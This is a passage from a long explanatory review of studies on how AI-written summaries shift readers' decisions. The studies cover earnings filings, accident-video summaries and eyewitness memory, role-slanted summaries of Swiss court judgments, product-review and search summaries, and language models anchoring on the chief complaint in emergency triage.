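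For filings, this cut the flip rate from 31.5 to 21.2 percent. For calls, the rate fell only from 24.9 to 22.1 percent, which could be due to chance. Because the prompt changed several things at once, it is unclear whether the model did better because it kept more caveats or because it knew what the reader had to decide. A person requesting a brief can ask for the caveats and state the decision. The duty manager, who asked for three sentences, could have added that she had to decide whether to close the intake before 06:00.

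Lee and colleagues' other remedy makes use of the disagreement between models. They call it Agentic Context Compression, and it works as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each summarize the source, using the prompt that asks for context.
2. A third step, run by an AI agent (a model that can use tools), looks for claims that appear in one summary and not in the other, or that differ between them.
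3. The agent searches the source for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them. It has to make at least four such checks.
4. It marks each claim as supported, unclear or overclaiming, and each important passage of the source as covered, partly covered or missed.
5. It picks the summary with less overclaiming or, if the two are about equal, the one that covers more of the source.

The agent is not allowed to edit the summary it picks. In early trials, its edits tended to break the context that the summary had preserved, and decisions flipped more often.

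In one earnings call from the audit, executives at the defense company Lockheed Martin described Golden Dome, a planned American missile defense system, as an opportunity too unsettled to quantify. They also said that the company had taken charges on older programs and could not rule out further problems. GPT-5.4 mini's summary listed Golden Dome among "the main new upside" and left out the warning about the older programs. DeepSeek's summary kept both caveats, and the agent chose it. The investor model was neutral after reading the full call or DeepSeek's summary, and bullish after reading GPT-5.4 mini's.

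The next table compares the methods.

| What the investor model read | Filings: flips (%) | Filings: TVD | Calls: flips (%) | Calls: TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full source again | 7.0 | 0.050 | 5.7 | 0.041 |
| The 20 most important facts | 31.5 | 0.153 | 24.9 | 0.128 |
| 20 points with context | 21.2 | 0.096 | 22.1 | 0.111 |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6 | 0.121 | 21.7 | 0.114 |
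| The better of two summaries, after an audit | 19.5 | 0.096 | 19.9 | 0.106 |
| The source with "uninformative" words deleted | 49.8 | 0.218 | 59.7 | 0.276 |

The last row shows LLMLingua, a program that shortens a text by deleting the words a small model predicts most easily. It flipped around half of all decisions, which suggests that predictable words can matter a good deal to a disclosure's meaning.

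Most of the improvement on filings came from the prompt rather than the audit. To isolate the audit's effect, Lee and colleagues compared it with a random choice between the same two summaries. The audit did better by 2.0 points on filings and 3.7 points on calls, but only the difference on calls was statistically significant. Audited summaries did not differ significantly from ordinary ones written with the context prompt for either kind of document. The audit also starts from disagreements between the two summaries, which would not reveal a caveat that both omit.

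The audit is cheap, however. Summarizing all the filings cost $6.69 with the simple prompt and $9.07 with the audit, or about two and three cents per filing. A firm using the audit would still have a flip rate nearly three times that of rereading.

### When a flip is an error

In all of these figures, a flip means that the investor model's conclusion from the summary differed from its conclusion from the full document. That second conclusion may itself be wrong. Long filings contain a lot of distracting material, so a good summary could lead to a better decision than the full filing.

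Lee and colleagues have some evidence that this happens. They tried their summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns for large investors, and scored it by how well its ranking of companies matched the ranking of their actual returns in the next quarter. With audited summaries, this correlation was 8.3 percent higher than with the full documents, which the flip rate treats as correct, and 23.8 percent higher than with simple summaries. The simple summaries therefore scored about an eighth lower than the full documents. The test covered 100 companies and three quarters, though, and even a small change in a correlation can be a large percentage if the correlation is small.

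The decision-makers in the main experiment were also models. A human analyst who has followed Lockheed Martin for years would know that Golden Dome had no settled budget, whatever the summary said. The investor model was instructed to ignore such knowledge, so it depended almost entirely on the summary.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) studies a case without such an order, in which chatbots store a user's preference for short answers and then leave out information the user needs. GPT-6 Luna played a non-expert user who read a reply and stated a plan, and another model judged whether the plan was harmful or uninformed. It judged 20 percent of plans to be so when the chatbot had no stored preference and 23 percent with one kind of stored preference. That was the only significant difference among six comparisons, and one such result in six can easily occur by chance.

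The reader's plans were seldom worse even after replies of only a few words, probably because the reader, GPT-6 Luna, filled the gaps from its own knowledge and became less confident when a reply was very short. It also said it would check first in 86 to 99 percent of cases. A person at home with a medical question may know less and check less often. Together, the two experiments suggest that an omission does the most damage when the reader can't supply the missing fact and has no sign that anything is missing.

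### A collision that the summaries left out

The facts missing from summaries of company filings are mostly qualifications. A summary can also leave out the main event, as Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, using videos of a simulated road accident.

The researchers used two animated clips, each 25 seconds long. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The clips differ only in the road sign, a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarized each clip five times, for a total of 20 summaries. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the prompt asked for a factual and neutral account of at least 300 words, without speculation.

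Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, they left out 51.6 percent of the central events, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). One stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road. An insurer or police sergeant who had only these summaries would conclude that nothing much had happened and have no reason to ask about injuries or reopen the file.

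Some summaries made the scene look more dangerous by adding cars and pedestrians that were not in the clip, or by describing erratic driving. But an invented vehicle at least gives someone a reason to look at the video, which a summary that leaves out the collision does not.

Shortage of space cannot explain the omission, because 300 words are plenty for 25 seconds of film. The models may have failed to detect the impact, rather than detected it and left it out, whereas Lee and colleagues' summarizers had every caveat in front of them as text. The reader is equally badly off in either case, but the remedies differ, because a prompt that asks for context will not recover an event that the model never detected. The test also used only two clips and one prompt, so the 95 percent figure does not show how often such systems miss accidents in general.

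### What a wrong summary did to people's memories

In the second part of the study, Sim, Eiger and Kohno had adults in the United States watch one of the accident clips and return 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. Some read a summary that named the right road sign, while others read one that named the wrong sign, such as a yield sign when the clip had shown a stop sign. All of them then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original video. The researchers analyzed the answers of 328 people.

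The sign was correctly identified by 83.6 percent of participants who had read an accurate summary and 44.8 percent of those who had read a misleading one, the latter being close to chance. According to a Russian account of the study, Khusainov's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), participants remembered the rest of the video well, averaging 91.4 percent on the 11 other questions.

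A driver must stop at a stop sign but may pass a yield sign without stopping if the way is clear, so a witness who misremembers which sign was there could change who gets the blame.

SmarterArticles traces this design to experiments published in 1978 by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, in which people saw slides of an accident and then received misleading information about a stop or yield sign. Psychologists call the result the misinformation effect. They have argued for decades over whether the later information overwrites a memory or fills a gap. The new figures don't settle this, because a participant who never noticed the sign would also report the summary's false detail.

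Sim, Eiger and Kohno planted the error themselves by swapping the sign in text that ChatGPT had written, so that everyone would read the same mistake. The experiment therefore shows how a wrong detail affects a witness, but not how often the models' own mistakes have that effect. It also did not test the omission from the first part. Nobody knows whether people who watched the collision and then read an account that left it out would begin to doubt that it happened. They seem less likely to doubt their memory of a car hitting a person than their memory of a road sign.

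Telling people that an AI wrote the summary did not protect them. Among those who read the wrong version, 46.3 percent of the people who thought an AI wrote it got the sign right, compared with 43.4 percent of those who thought a professional transcriber wrote it. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 80 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It found no link with how much people trusted AI or how often they used chatbots.

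Sim, Eiger and Kohno doubt that someone who was present can be relied on to correct a bad summary, because the summary may change what that person remembers. Eiger told Neuroscience News that she worries about police departments using summarization tools without rigorous testing. An officer who reads the software's account before writing a statement may correct a few errors and adopt the rest.

Checking against a recording works better than checking against memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident and changed their perceptions of it, especially among those who identified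 strongly with the police. Two safeguards, actively looking for errors and watching the officer's body camera footage, both largely removed these effects. Knowing that a machine wrote a text evidently helps less than having a task or a source that makes readers look for its mistakes.

### Summaries of one judgment for two sides

In the cases discussed so far, nobody asked for a slanted account. Lawyers often do, and a summary written for one side will leave out different facts from one written for the other. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tested how strongly OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B adapt to the role in the prompt.

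The researchers had each model summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court four times. Half the decisions were in criminal law and half in private law. For criminal cases, the four versions were for a judge, a prosecutor, a defense attorney and no specific reader. For private cases, attorneys for the two parties replaced the prosecutor and the defense attorney. The prompts followed each profession's duties in Switzerland, so the prosecutor's prompt included the duty to consider evidence on both sides. The defense attorney's prompt asked for arguments that support the client, then facts that back up those arguments, then replies to likely objections.

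Other models then listed the facts in each judgment and checked which ones each summary contained. Summaries for attorneys contained fewer facts than those for judges or for no stated reader, even though they were not shorter. For criminal cases, o1's summaries averaged 670 words for the defense attorney and 380 for the judge, so the extra words were argument.

However, the summaries did not mainly omit facts that hurt the client. Cho and colleagues calculated the share of favorable facts that a summary kept minus the share of unfavorable ones, so a positive score favors the defense. A summary that kept 50 percent of the facts that help the defendant and 46 percent of those that hurt would score 0.04. Two judge models computed the following scores for criminal cases.

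| Summary written for | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Defense attorney | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Judge | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| No stated reader | 0.047 | 0.048 |

As expected, the defense attorney's version leaned further toward the defendant than the prosecutor's. But all the scores are tiny, and the summaries written for no stated reader leaned furthest. Judging by these scores alone, the role hardly affected which side's facts the summaries kept.

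Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much larger difference. They read summaries of ten cases and judged whether each summary favored the defense in criminal cases or the plaintiff in private ones. They rated all of o1's summaries for the defense attorney as favorable to the defense, but fewer than 20 percent of those for the prosecutor. The sample was small, and the annotators agreed only moderately on criminal cases and less on private ones. Still, differences in the number of included facts can't explain so large a contrast. The lawyers were probably responding to what the defense version put first and which arguments it emphasized, which a count of facts doesn't measure. A shift in emphasis or tone can slant a summary that omits nothing.

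A defense attorney who asks for the defense's version knows she is getting one side's account. Cho and colleagues are more concerned about a chatbot that infers a user's role from earlier conversations and adapts without saying so, which they call "stakeholder drift bias". They did not test for it, but if it occurs, a prosecutor and a defense attorney could each ask for a plain summary of the same judgment and start negotiating from different accounts, each believing theirs is neutral.

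They suggest, among other things, showing readers side by side what the summaries for different roles leave out. This resembles Lee and colleagues' audit, except that it compares summaries for two roles instead of from two models. Readers would also know which paragraphs of the judgment to open.

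## Tone and placement: product reviews and search results

The lawyers who read o1's summaries of Swiss judgments probably reacted to tone and to which information came first, but nobody had varied either one separately. Three experiments with ordinary readers, using product reviews and search results, come closer to that. The readers said what they thought of a camera or a health issue and what they would do about it.

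### How often a summary changes the tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42 percent of cases.

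They also measured whether summaries gave too much weight to the opening of the source. They split each source into three equal parts and used a program to score how similar each summary was in meaning to the first and middle parts. A summary counted as overweighting the opening if its score for the first part was at least 0.05 higher than its score for the middle. By this measure, 10.12 percent of summaries overweighted the opening.

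Both figures are rough. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings for 92 percent of a test set. If it independently mislabeled 8 percent of sources and 8 percent of summaries, about 15 percent of pairs would contain a wrong label, and most of those would look like a change of tone. The real share of false changes is probably lower, since the model is likely to mislabel an ambiguous review and its summary in the same way.

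A summary can also change a review's sentiment label without distorting the review. One reviewer liked a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpapers but complained about its storage, connections and battery, and returned it. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral but labeled GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary mentions the customization and the apps, lists the faults and reports the return. A shopper might well think the summary is closer to the reviewer's verdict than the neutral label is.

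A peer reviewer of the paper pointed out that summarizing always involves choosing what to emphasize. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had picked tasks where the summarizer should not make such choices, and agreed that they had no comparison with human summarizers. Their reply is fairly convincing for reviews but less so for interviews, which usually have dull parts.

Another problem with the measure of overweighting is that it probably reflects something besides coverage. An earlier draft, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), tested summarizing the beginning, middle and end of each review separately and giving each part equal space. This should remove any bias toward the opening, but with one model, Llama 3 8B, it raised the share of overweighted openings from 7.0 to 15.1 percent.

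The draft's other remedies also worked poorly. Making negative words less probable cut changes of tone in Llama's review summaries from 14.5 to 13.6 percent, but raised the overweighting of openings to 18.4 percent. When told to be an unbiased summarizer, the model changed the tone slightly more often than before. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, none of the 18 methods the team tried worked in all cases.

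The models were small or old by the standards of 2026, but the two newest, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, overweighted the opening in 13 to 24 percent of summaries, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the other four.

### Buying after a flattering summary

In the second part of the study, seventy participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or models' summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the originals. In their reply to the peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues add that people would also pay 4.5 percent more after reading the summary.

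The 32-point effect is large, but the decision was hypothetical. The researchers also chose summaries with an extreme change of tone, in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, rather than a random sample. The figure therefore measures how much a bad error matters once it has happened. The average effect of reading summaries instead of reviews also depends on how often such errors happen.

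As a rough guide, the earlier draft covers four of the six models, and about 4 percent of each one's review summaries had moved from neutral or negative to positive. If each of those summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average effect would be 0.04 × 32, or about 1.3 points.

Even that may have the wrong sign. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6 to 7 percent of summaries by three of the models and 21 percent of those by Phi-3. UC San Diego's announcement attributes the extra purchases to positive framing, which is right for the summaries people saw. Over a whole shop's reviews, the same models would more often have made a product sound less appealing. Nobody has tested how readers respond to summaries that turn positive reviews neutral.

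The headline figure has a second, purely arithmetic fault. The paper's abstract states that people are "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary, but the difference between 52 and 84 percent is 32 percentage points. Relative to the 52 percent who would have bought anyway, that is an increase of about 60 percent, which can be checked against the unrounded shares of 83.7 and 52.3 percent in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. Someone who took "32% more likely" literally would expect purchases to rise from 52 to 69 percent.

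It is also unclear what the 52 percent means. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants chose between two makers of each product, one of which had the flattering summary. If so, 52 percent is about what random choice would give, and it does not mean that half the readers of a lukewarm review wanted the product.

### Praise and warnings

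Alessa and colleagues tested people only on changes toward praise. Changes toward criticism matter at least as much for judgments of risk, and two larger experiments include them.

In the first study, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search result pages about four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle of the page that stressed either benefits or harms. Participants then reported their attitude to the issue, how likely they were to act in related ways, and their support for related policies.

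The next table gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive number means a more favorable response, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| | Benefits summary vs none | Harms summary vs none | Benefits: top vs middle | Harms: top vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25* | −0.27* | 0.10 | −0.17* |
| Intentions | 0.09 | −0.21* | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Policy support | 0.04 | −0.23* | −0.02 | −0.07 |

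An effect of 0.27 standard deviations is modest, but it came from one paragraph on one page. It would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile.

Summaries that warned and summaries that praised changed attitudes by about the same amount, but only the warnings clearly changed intentions and policy support as well. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds directly and could not confirm that warnings had a larger effect, since the difference could be due to chance for both intentions (p = 0.27) and policy support (p = 0.10).

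In the second experiment, the pull of negative summaries was much clearer. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a product for a friend. There were four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each one, participants saw three things in turn:

1. The title, picture and description from the product's Amazon page.
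2. Either an AI summary of customer reviews or a set of four actual reviews.
3. Whichever of the two they had not yet seen.

After each step, participants rated their attitude to the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The positive reviews were the top-ranked four- and five-star ones, and the negative reviews were the top-ranked one- and two-star ones. The researchers took Amazon's own summaries and reversed their judgments by hand, changing a camera's "fast" autofocus to "slow", for example, so the positive and negative versions covered the same features in the same order. Over the four products, each person saw every combination of positive or negative summary and positive or negative reviews.

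Wang and colleagues report regression coefficients. For a reader whose rating was average before the summary appeared, these imply the following shifts in the summary's direction, in points on the five-point scale.

| | Summary before the reviews | Summary after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Attitude, negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Likelihood of buying, positive summary | 0.30 | 0.21 |
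| Likelihood of buying, negative summary | 1.35 | 0.56 |

A negative summary in first position moved attitudes about five times as far as a positive one. Wang and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that bad reviews affect sales more than good ones do. That may be right, but the rating scale probably accounts for part of the difference. Participants had just read the seller's own description, which is unlikely to leave a bad impression, and someone who starts at 4 out of 5 can rise by only one point but fall by three. The regression adjusts for each person's earlier rating, but it applies the same adjustment to positive and negative summaries, so it cannot remove the effect of the scale.

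The two experiments are therefore compatible. Xu and colleagues used contested issues, on which people presumably started nearer the middle of the scale, and found about equal effects on attitudes. When people already like something, criticism has more room to change their opinion than praise does.

### Before or after the source

The position of a summary affected the results of both experiments, though by different amounts. On the search pages, a summary at the top shifted attitudes more than one in the middle. Position accounted for only about 0.4 percent of the variation in attitudes, compared with about 5 percent for the presence of a summary. If the "summary vs none" figures weight the two positions equally, a harms summary moved attitudes by about 0.35 standard deviations at the top and 0.18 in the middle. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

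In the shopping experiment, order mattered more. Averaged over praise and criticism, an AI summary moved attitudes by 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and 0.39 points when it came after. The reviews moved attitudes by about the same amount whether they came before or after the summary.

When reviews and summaries conflicted, the reviews changed attitudes more. Only 22.5 percent of attitude ratings stayed the same after people read the reviews, compared with 46.2 percent after they read the summary. The coefficients imply that reviews moved attitudes by about 1.4 points and summaries by about 0.7. The reasons participants gave included "I listen to people over AI."

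Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchors judgment and that only user reviews can displace an anchor. Part of this claim goes beyond their test, which compared how far people's opinions moved when the summary came first or second, not where those opinions ended up. Contradictory reviews moved people about twice as far as contradictory summaries did, so most people who read both probably finished nearer the reviews in either order.

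A summary that comes first has its greatest effect on people who stop there, and many do. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis that found Google users are less likely to click on links when a page has an AI summary. Amazon and Google both put the summary first. Wang and colleagues suggest moving the summary below some of the reviews, linking its claims to the reviews behind them, or warning readers when its tone differs from the ratings. Moving it would probably work, but it would also remove some of the convenience that makes people want a summary.

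### The belief-adjustment model

People can reach different beliefs from the same evidence depending on its order, although someone who weighed two independent pieces by the rules of probability would reach the same belief either way. The best-known explanation is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In this model, people treat their current belief as an anchor and adjust it for new evidence, by an amount that depends on where the anchor is.

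Suppose belief runs from 0 to 1 and the strength of a piece of evidence from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favor). When someone updates after every item, the model in its simplest form is

new belief = old belief + weight × strength

The weight is 1 − old belief for evidence in favor, and the old belief itself for evidence against. The full model also multiplies each weight by the person's sensitivity to that kind of evidence, but here both sensitivities are 1. The same evidence therefore changes a belief more when it contradicts a strong belief or supports a weak one.

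The duty manager from the earlier example initially puts the chance of a spill at 0.3, then receives two messages. A boatman has smelled solvent near the intake, which she counts as evidence of strength 0.4. A technician has found that the probe missed its last cleaning, which she counts as evidence of strength −0.4.

If the smell comes first, her belief rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.58, and the missed cleaning then lowers it by 0.58 × 0.4, to 0.35. If the cleaning comes first, her belief falls to 0.18, and the smell then raises it by 0.82 × 0.4, to 0.51. Her threshold for closing the intake before the laboratory reports its results is 0.4, so she waits in the first case and closes it in the second. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the later message has more influence on her final belief.

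The result changes if she reads both messages before forming a view. According to the model, people then combine the items into one impression and adjust once, and earlier items tend to count for more. Suppose, for illustration, that the first message gets 70 percent of the weight and the second 30 percent. With the smell first, the combined strength is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.16, and her belief becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.16, or about 0.41. With the cleaning first, it becomes 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.25.

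| | She updates after each message | She judges once, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Smell, then missed cleaning | 0.35, wait | 0.41, close |
| Missed cleaning, then smell | 0.51, close | 0.25, wait |

Primacy is an advantage for early information, and recency is an advantage for late information. Hogarth and Einhorn's main claim is that the same person can show either, depending on when she commits to a judgment. They also expected people to update step by step when items were long or complicated, even if they had to answer only at the end. They expected attention to fade over a long series, which favors early information.

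The search experiment fits the second column. Participants looked at a whole page before answering, and a summary at the top did somewhat better than one in the middle. A simpler explanation is that some people never read as far as the middle of the page.

The shopping experiment should belong to the first column, because participants gave ratings after every step. The model therefore predicts that the later source will have more influence. Later reviews fit this prediction, since they could overturn an earlier summary, but later summaries did not. To explain this, the model must assign less strength to a summary once the reader has seen some real reviews. That assumption is reasonable, but it was added after the fact.

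The model accounts better for the larger effect of criticism. Evidence of strength 0.4 moves a reader at 0.8 up by 0.08 if it is favorable and down by 0.32 if it is unfavorable. The drop is four times the rise, though the model assumes no special sensitivity to bad news.

Someone who asks for three sentences and then decides is in the second column, so the opening sentence of the brief may count for more than it should. Alessa and colleagues' figures on openings suggest that the writer of the brief may also give too much weight to the start of its source. The engineer's report began with the high reading at the intake, so a model with this tendency would keep the reading and might well put it first again. None of these three experiments tested whether the order of sentences in a short brief sways its readers.

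### What readers thought had moved them

After each product, Wang and colleagues' participants ranked the description, the AI summary and the reviews by helpfulness. The reviews had the best average rank, 1.33, followed by the description at 2.31 and the summary at 2.36.

Wang and colleagues compared these rankings with how far each source had moved the person's ratings. The two matched in about two thirds of cases. In about 28 percent, the summary had moved the person more, but the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. The opposite mistake occurred in only about 5 percent. They call the more common mistake unrecognized reliance and distinguish it from trusting AI too much. These readers' ratings had moved even though they were already skeptical of the summary, so a label urging skepticism would only repeat what they already believed.

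The 28 percent figure probably overstates the problem, because helpfulness is different from influence and the measure credits whichever source came first. Suppose a critical summary moves someone from 4 to 2, and four angry reviews then leave her at 2. The measure attributes the whole change to the summary. But she may correctly rank the reviews as more helpful, because they convinced her that the summary was right. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed to it before seeing the data. It is better evidence that people are poor at noticing which source moved them first than that they would act differently if they noticed.

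Disagreement between the summary and the reviews usefully made participants less likely to feel ready to decide. When the two agreed, 89.3 percent of responses indicated that the participant had enough information, compared with 80.6 percent when they conflicted. People who had seen only good reviews asked for bad ones, and those who had seen only bad reviews asked for good ones. A reader who has only the summary gets no such prompt to look further, so the manager would have one less reason to phone the engineer.

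### Shopping, opinions and danger

These effects could be larger or smaller for someone reading about a possible spill. Alessa told UC San Diego that the experiment was low-stakes and that "in a high-stakes setting, the impact could be much more extreme." But people who stand to lose £200,000 may read more carefully than people paid a small fee to imagine buying a headlamp, and they may check the source. No experiment here varied the stakes, so there is no evidence either way.

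Of the differences that are easier to reason about, the most important is that none of the participants was short of time. A shopper who puts off buying a dog leash loses almost nothing, so D, the cost of delay, is close to zero, and a summary cannot distort it. These experiments are about how good or bad something seems, so they don't show whether a summary can make a reader feel that there is no time to wait.

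Purchases and decisions about danger also tend to have different thresholds. A person choosing between two kettles takes whichever seems better, so a small change in belief can decide the choice when the two are close. Many decisions about danger have a threshold far from 0.5, like the orchardist's 0.05 or the manager's 0.1 when no laboratory result is coming. A brief could move someone across such a threshold while changing their belief too little to show on a five-point attitude scale, and we can infer little about how often that would happen from a 32-point change in purchases.

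The effects of tone may carry over better, at least in direction. People usually assume at first that nothing is wrong, and at the water company seven alarms in ten are false. In the belief-adjustment model, a reader who starts with a 0.3 belief that an alarm is real gives evidence of danger a weight of 0.7 and evidence of safety a weight of 0.3. An alarming brief would therefore move her further than an equally strong reassuring one, just as criticism moved the shoppers in Wang and colleagues' study further than praise did.

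Of the three experiments, the one on search pages comes closest to testing judgments of danger, because it asked about health and its warnings shifted what people said they would do. The warnings had a larger effect on intentions and policy support among people who trusted AI than among those who did not. But Xu and colleagues found no sign that trust, or familiarity with the issue, changed the effect of a warning on attitudes. Praise, by contrast, worked better on people who trusted AI or knew little about the subject. An alarming summary may therefore affect the beliefs of readers who would dismiss a reassuring one. Xu and colleagues measured stated intentions after a single mock page, and these may differ from what people would do about a real hazard.

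Stronger language does not necessarily make a warning more effective. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had models rewrite political news in a neutral or an extreme tone and showed the results to about 180 Americans, while another 45 read the original. The extreme versions aroused more negative emotion but seemed less trustworthy. The effect was probably small, since Khatiwada and colleagues describe the changes from tone as minimal, but it suggests that a model could raise alarm only so far through tone alone. By contrast, the negative camera summary in Wang and colleagues' experiment read like an ordinary Amazon summary, with the same features in the same order and a few words changed.

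## Summaries and triage in medicine

An emergency department has to judge how long each new arrival can safely wait, and most American departments record this judgment on a standard five-level scale. Researchers can count shifts in urgency as changes of level.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. On the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. Training slides from Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center reduce the index to four questions, which a nurse asks in order:

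1. Does the patient need immediate life-saving treatment, for example because of shock or an active seizure? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is this a patient who should not wait, because of a high-risk condition, confusion or severe pain? If so, level 2.
3. How many kinds of resources will the patient need? Blood and urine tests together count as one, an X-ray counts as another and a prescription refill doesn't count. A patient who needs none is level 5, and one who needs a single resource is level 4.
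4. If the patient needs two or more, are the vital signs in the danger zone? For an adult, that means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92 percent. If so, the nurse considers level 2. Otherwise the patient is level 3.

Questions 1, 2 and 4 are about D, the harm from delay. Question 3 is mostly about how much work the patient will create for the department. If a summary leaves out the need for an X-ray, a patient could drop from level 4 to level 5 even though nobody thinks it has become safer for her to wait. A move between levels 2 and 3 matters much more.

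*ELICITED* (2026), which describes a way of simulating triage conversations, notes that rating a patient too low may delay urgent treatment, while rating one too high takes staff and beds from others. Nurses make both errors. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Revisions focus on enhanced use of algorithm to avoid misinterpretations* (2023), which announced the fifth edition of the Emergency Severity Index, acknowledges that triage accuracy varies widely.

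### A warning from 2024

In a January 2024 viewpoint article in the *JAMA* network, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan warned about summaries of medical records. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) quotes their central claim: "Variations in summary length, organization, and tone could all nudge clinician interpretations". They pointed out that there is no single correct way to select and order the data, and that a slightly different prompt can produce a different summary, so two physicians could read different accurate summaries of the same patient.

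Their example, however, is an error. A chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the model's summary added "fever". According to EHRIntelligence, the added word could lead a physician to diagnose pneumonia when they otherwise might not have. Anyone who compares the summary with the report can find this error, but the comparison would not reveal a nudge from an accurate summary, like either brief about the water intake.

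Goodman, Yi and Morgan also argued that the US Food and Drug Administration would have little clear authority over most of these tools, because they produce general text instead of specific predictions or numbers. So a program that prints "high risk" beside a patient's name could face regulation, while one that gives the same impression through its choice of facts might not.

The article presented a prediction without experimental evidence. Researchers have since tested parts of the prediction, more often on language models than on physicians.

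### Two patients with the same complaint

The most detailed test of models' urgency ratings is *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026). Six models assigned ESI levels, first from completed hospital records and then from conversations between a nurse and a patient. The test used 425 simulated conversations, most of them made with *TriageSim* (2026), in which one language model plays a nurse following a triage scale and another plays the patient. Two experienced emergency clinicians wrote 50 more.

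The models read each conversation in stages. They gave a level after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and again after 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the remaining turns. In a 20-turn conversation, that means after turns 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

Srirag and colleagues have not released the conversations, which are based on protected hospital records. The two women below are invented, and their triage levels follow the rules the researchers gave the models.

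| Turns | First woman | Level | Second woman | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Bad headache since this morning | 3 | Bad headache since this morning | 3 |
| 5–8 | Like the migraine she gets every month; pain now mild | 4 | Came on within seconds; the worst of her life | 2 |
| 9–12 | Normal pulse, breathing and oxygen | 4 | Stiff neck; has vomited twice | 2 |
| 13–16 | Took her last tablet an hour ago and it is working | 5 | Takes a blood-thinning drug | 2 |
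| 17–20 | Came for a new prescription | 5 | Stops responding to the nurse | 1 |

After four turns, level 3 is a reasonable guess for both, since a headache might require a scan and blood tests. The first woman then turns out to need no resources, and the second needs life-saving treatment. A model that kept to its first guess would overstate the first woman's urgency by two levels and understate the second's by two.

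Srirag and colleagues scored the models by quadratic weighted kappa, which counts an error of one level as 1, two levels as 4 and four levels as 16. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the correct levels, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A model that called everyone level 3 would also score 0. The measure gives the two women's errors equal weight, although only one error is likely to be fatal.

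The table shows the scores for the simulated cases.

| Model | Completed record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

No model's ratings improved appreciably when it read the remaining four fifths of the conversation, and the two Qwen models became significantly worse. The models did better on the conversations written by clinicians, scoring 0.42 to 0.64 after four turns, but reading further again brought no significant gain. In both sets, their ratings clustered at levels 2 and 3. Every model underestimated the urgency of level 1 patients at every stage.

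### Fixed on the first complaint, or insensitive to evidence

Srirag and colleagues call this "anchoring" on the chief complaint. Deleting the first four turns of the simulated conversations lowered scores at the first stage by 0.02 to 0.21, while deleting later turns hardly changed scores.

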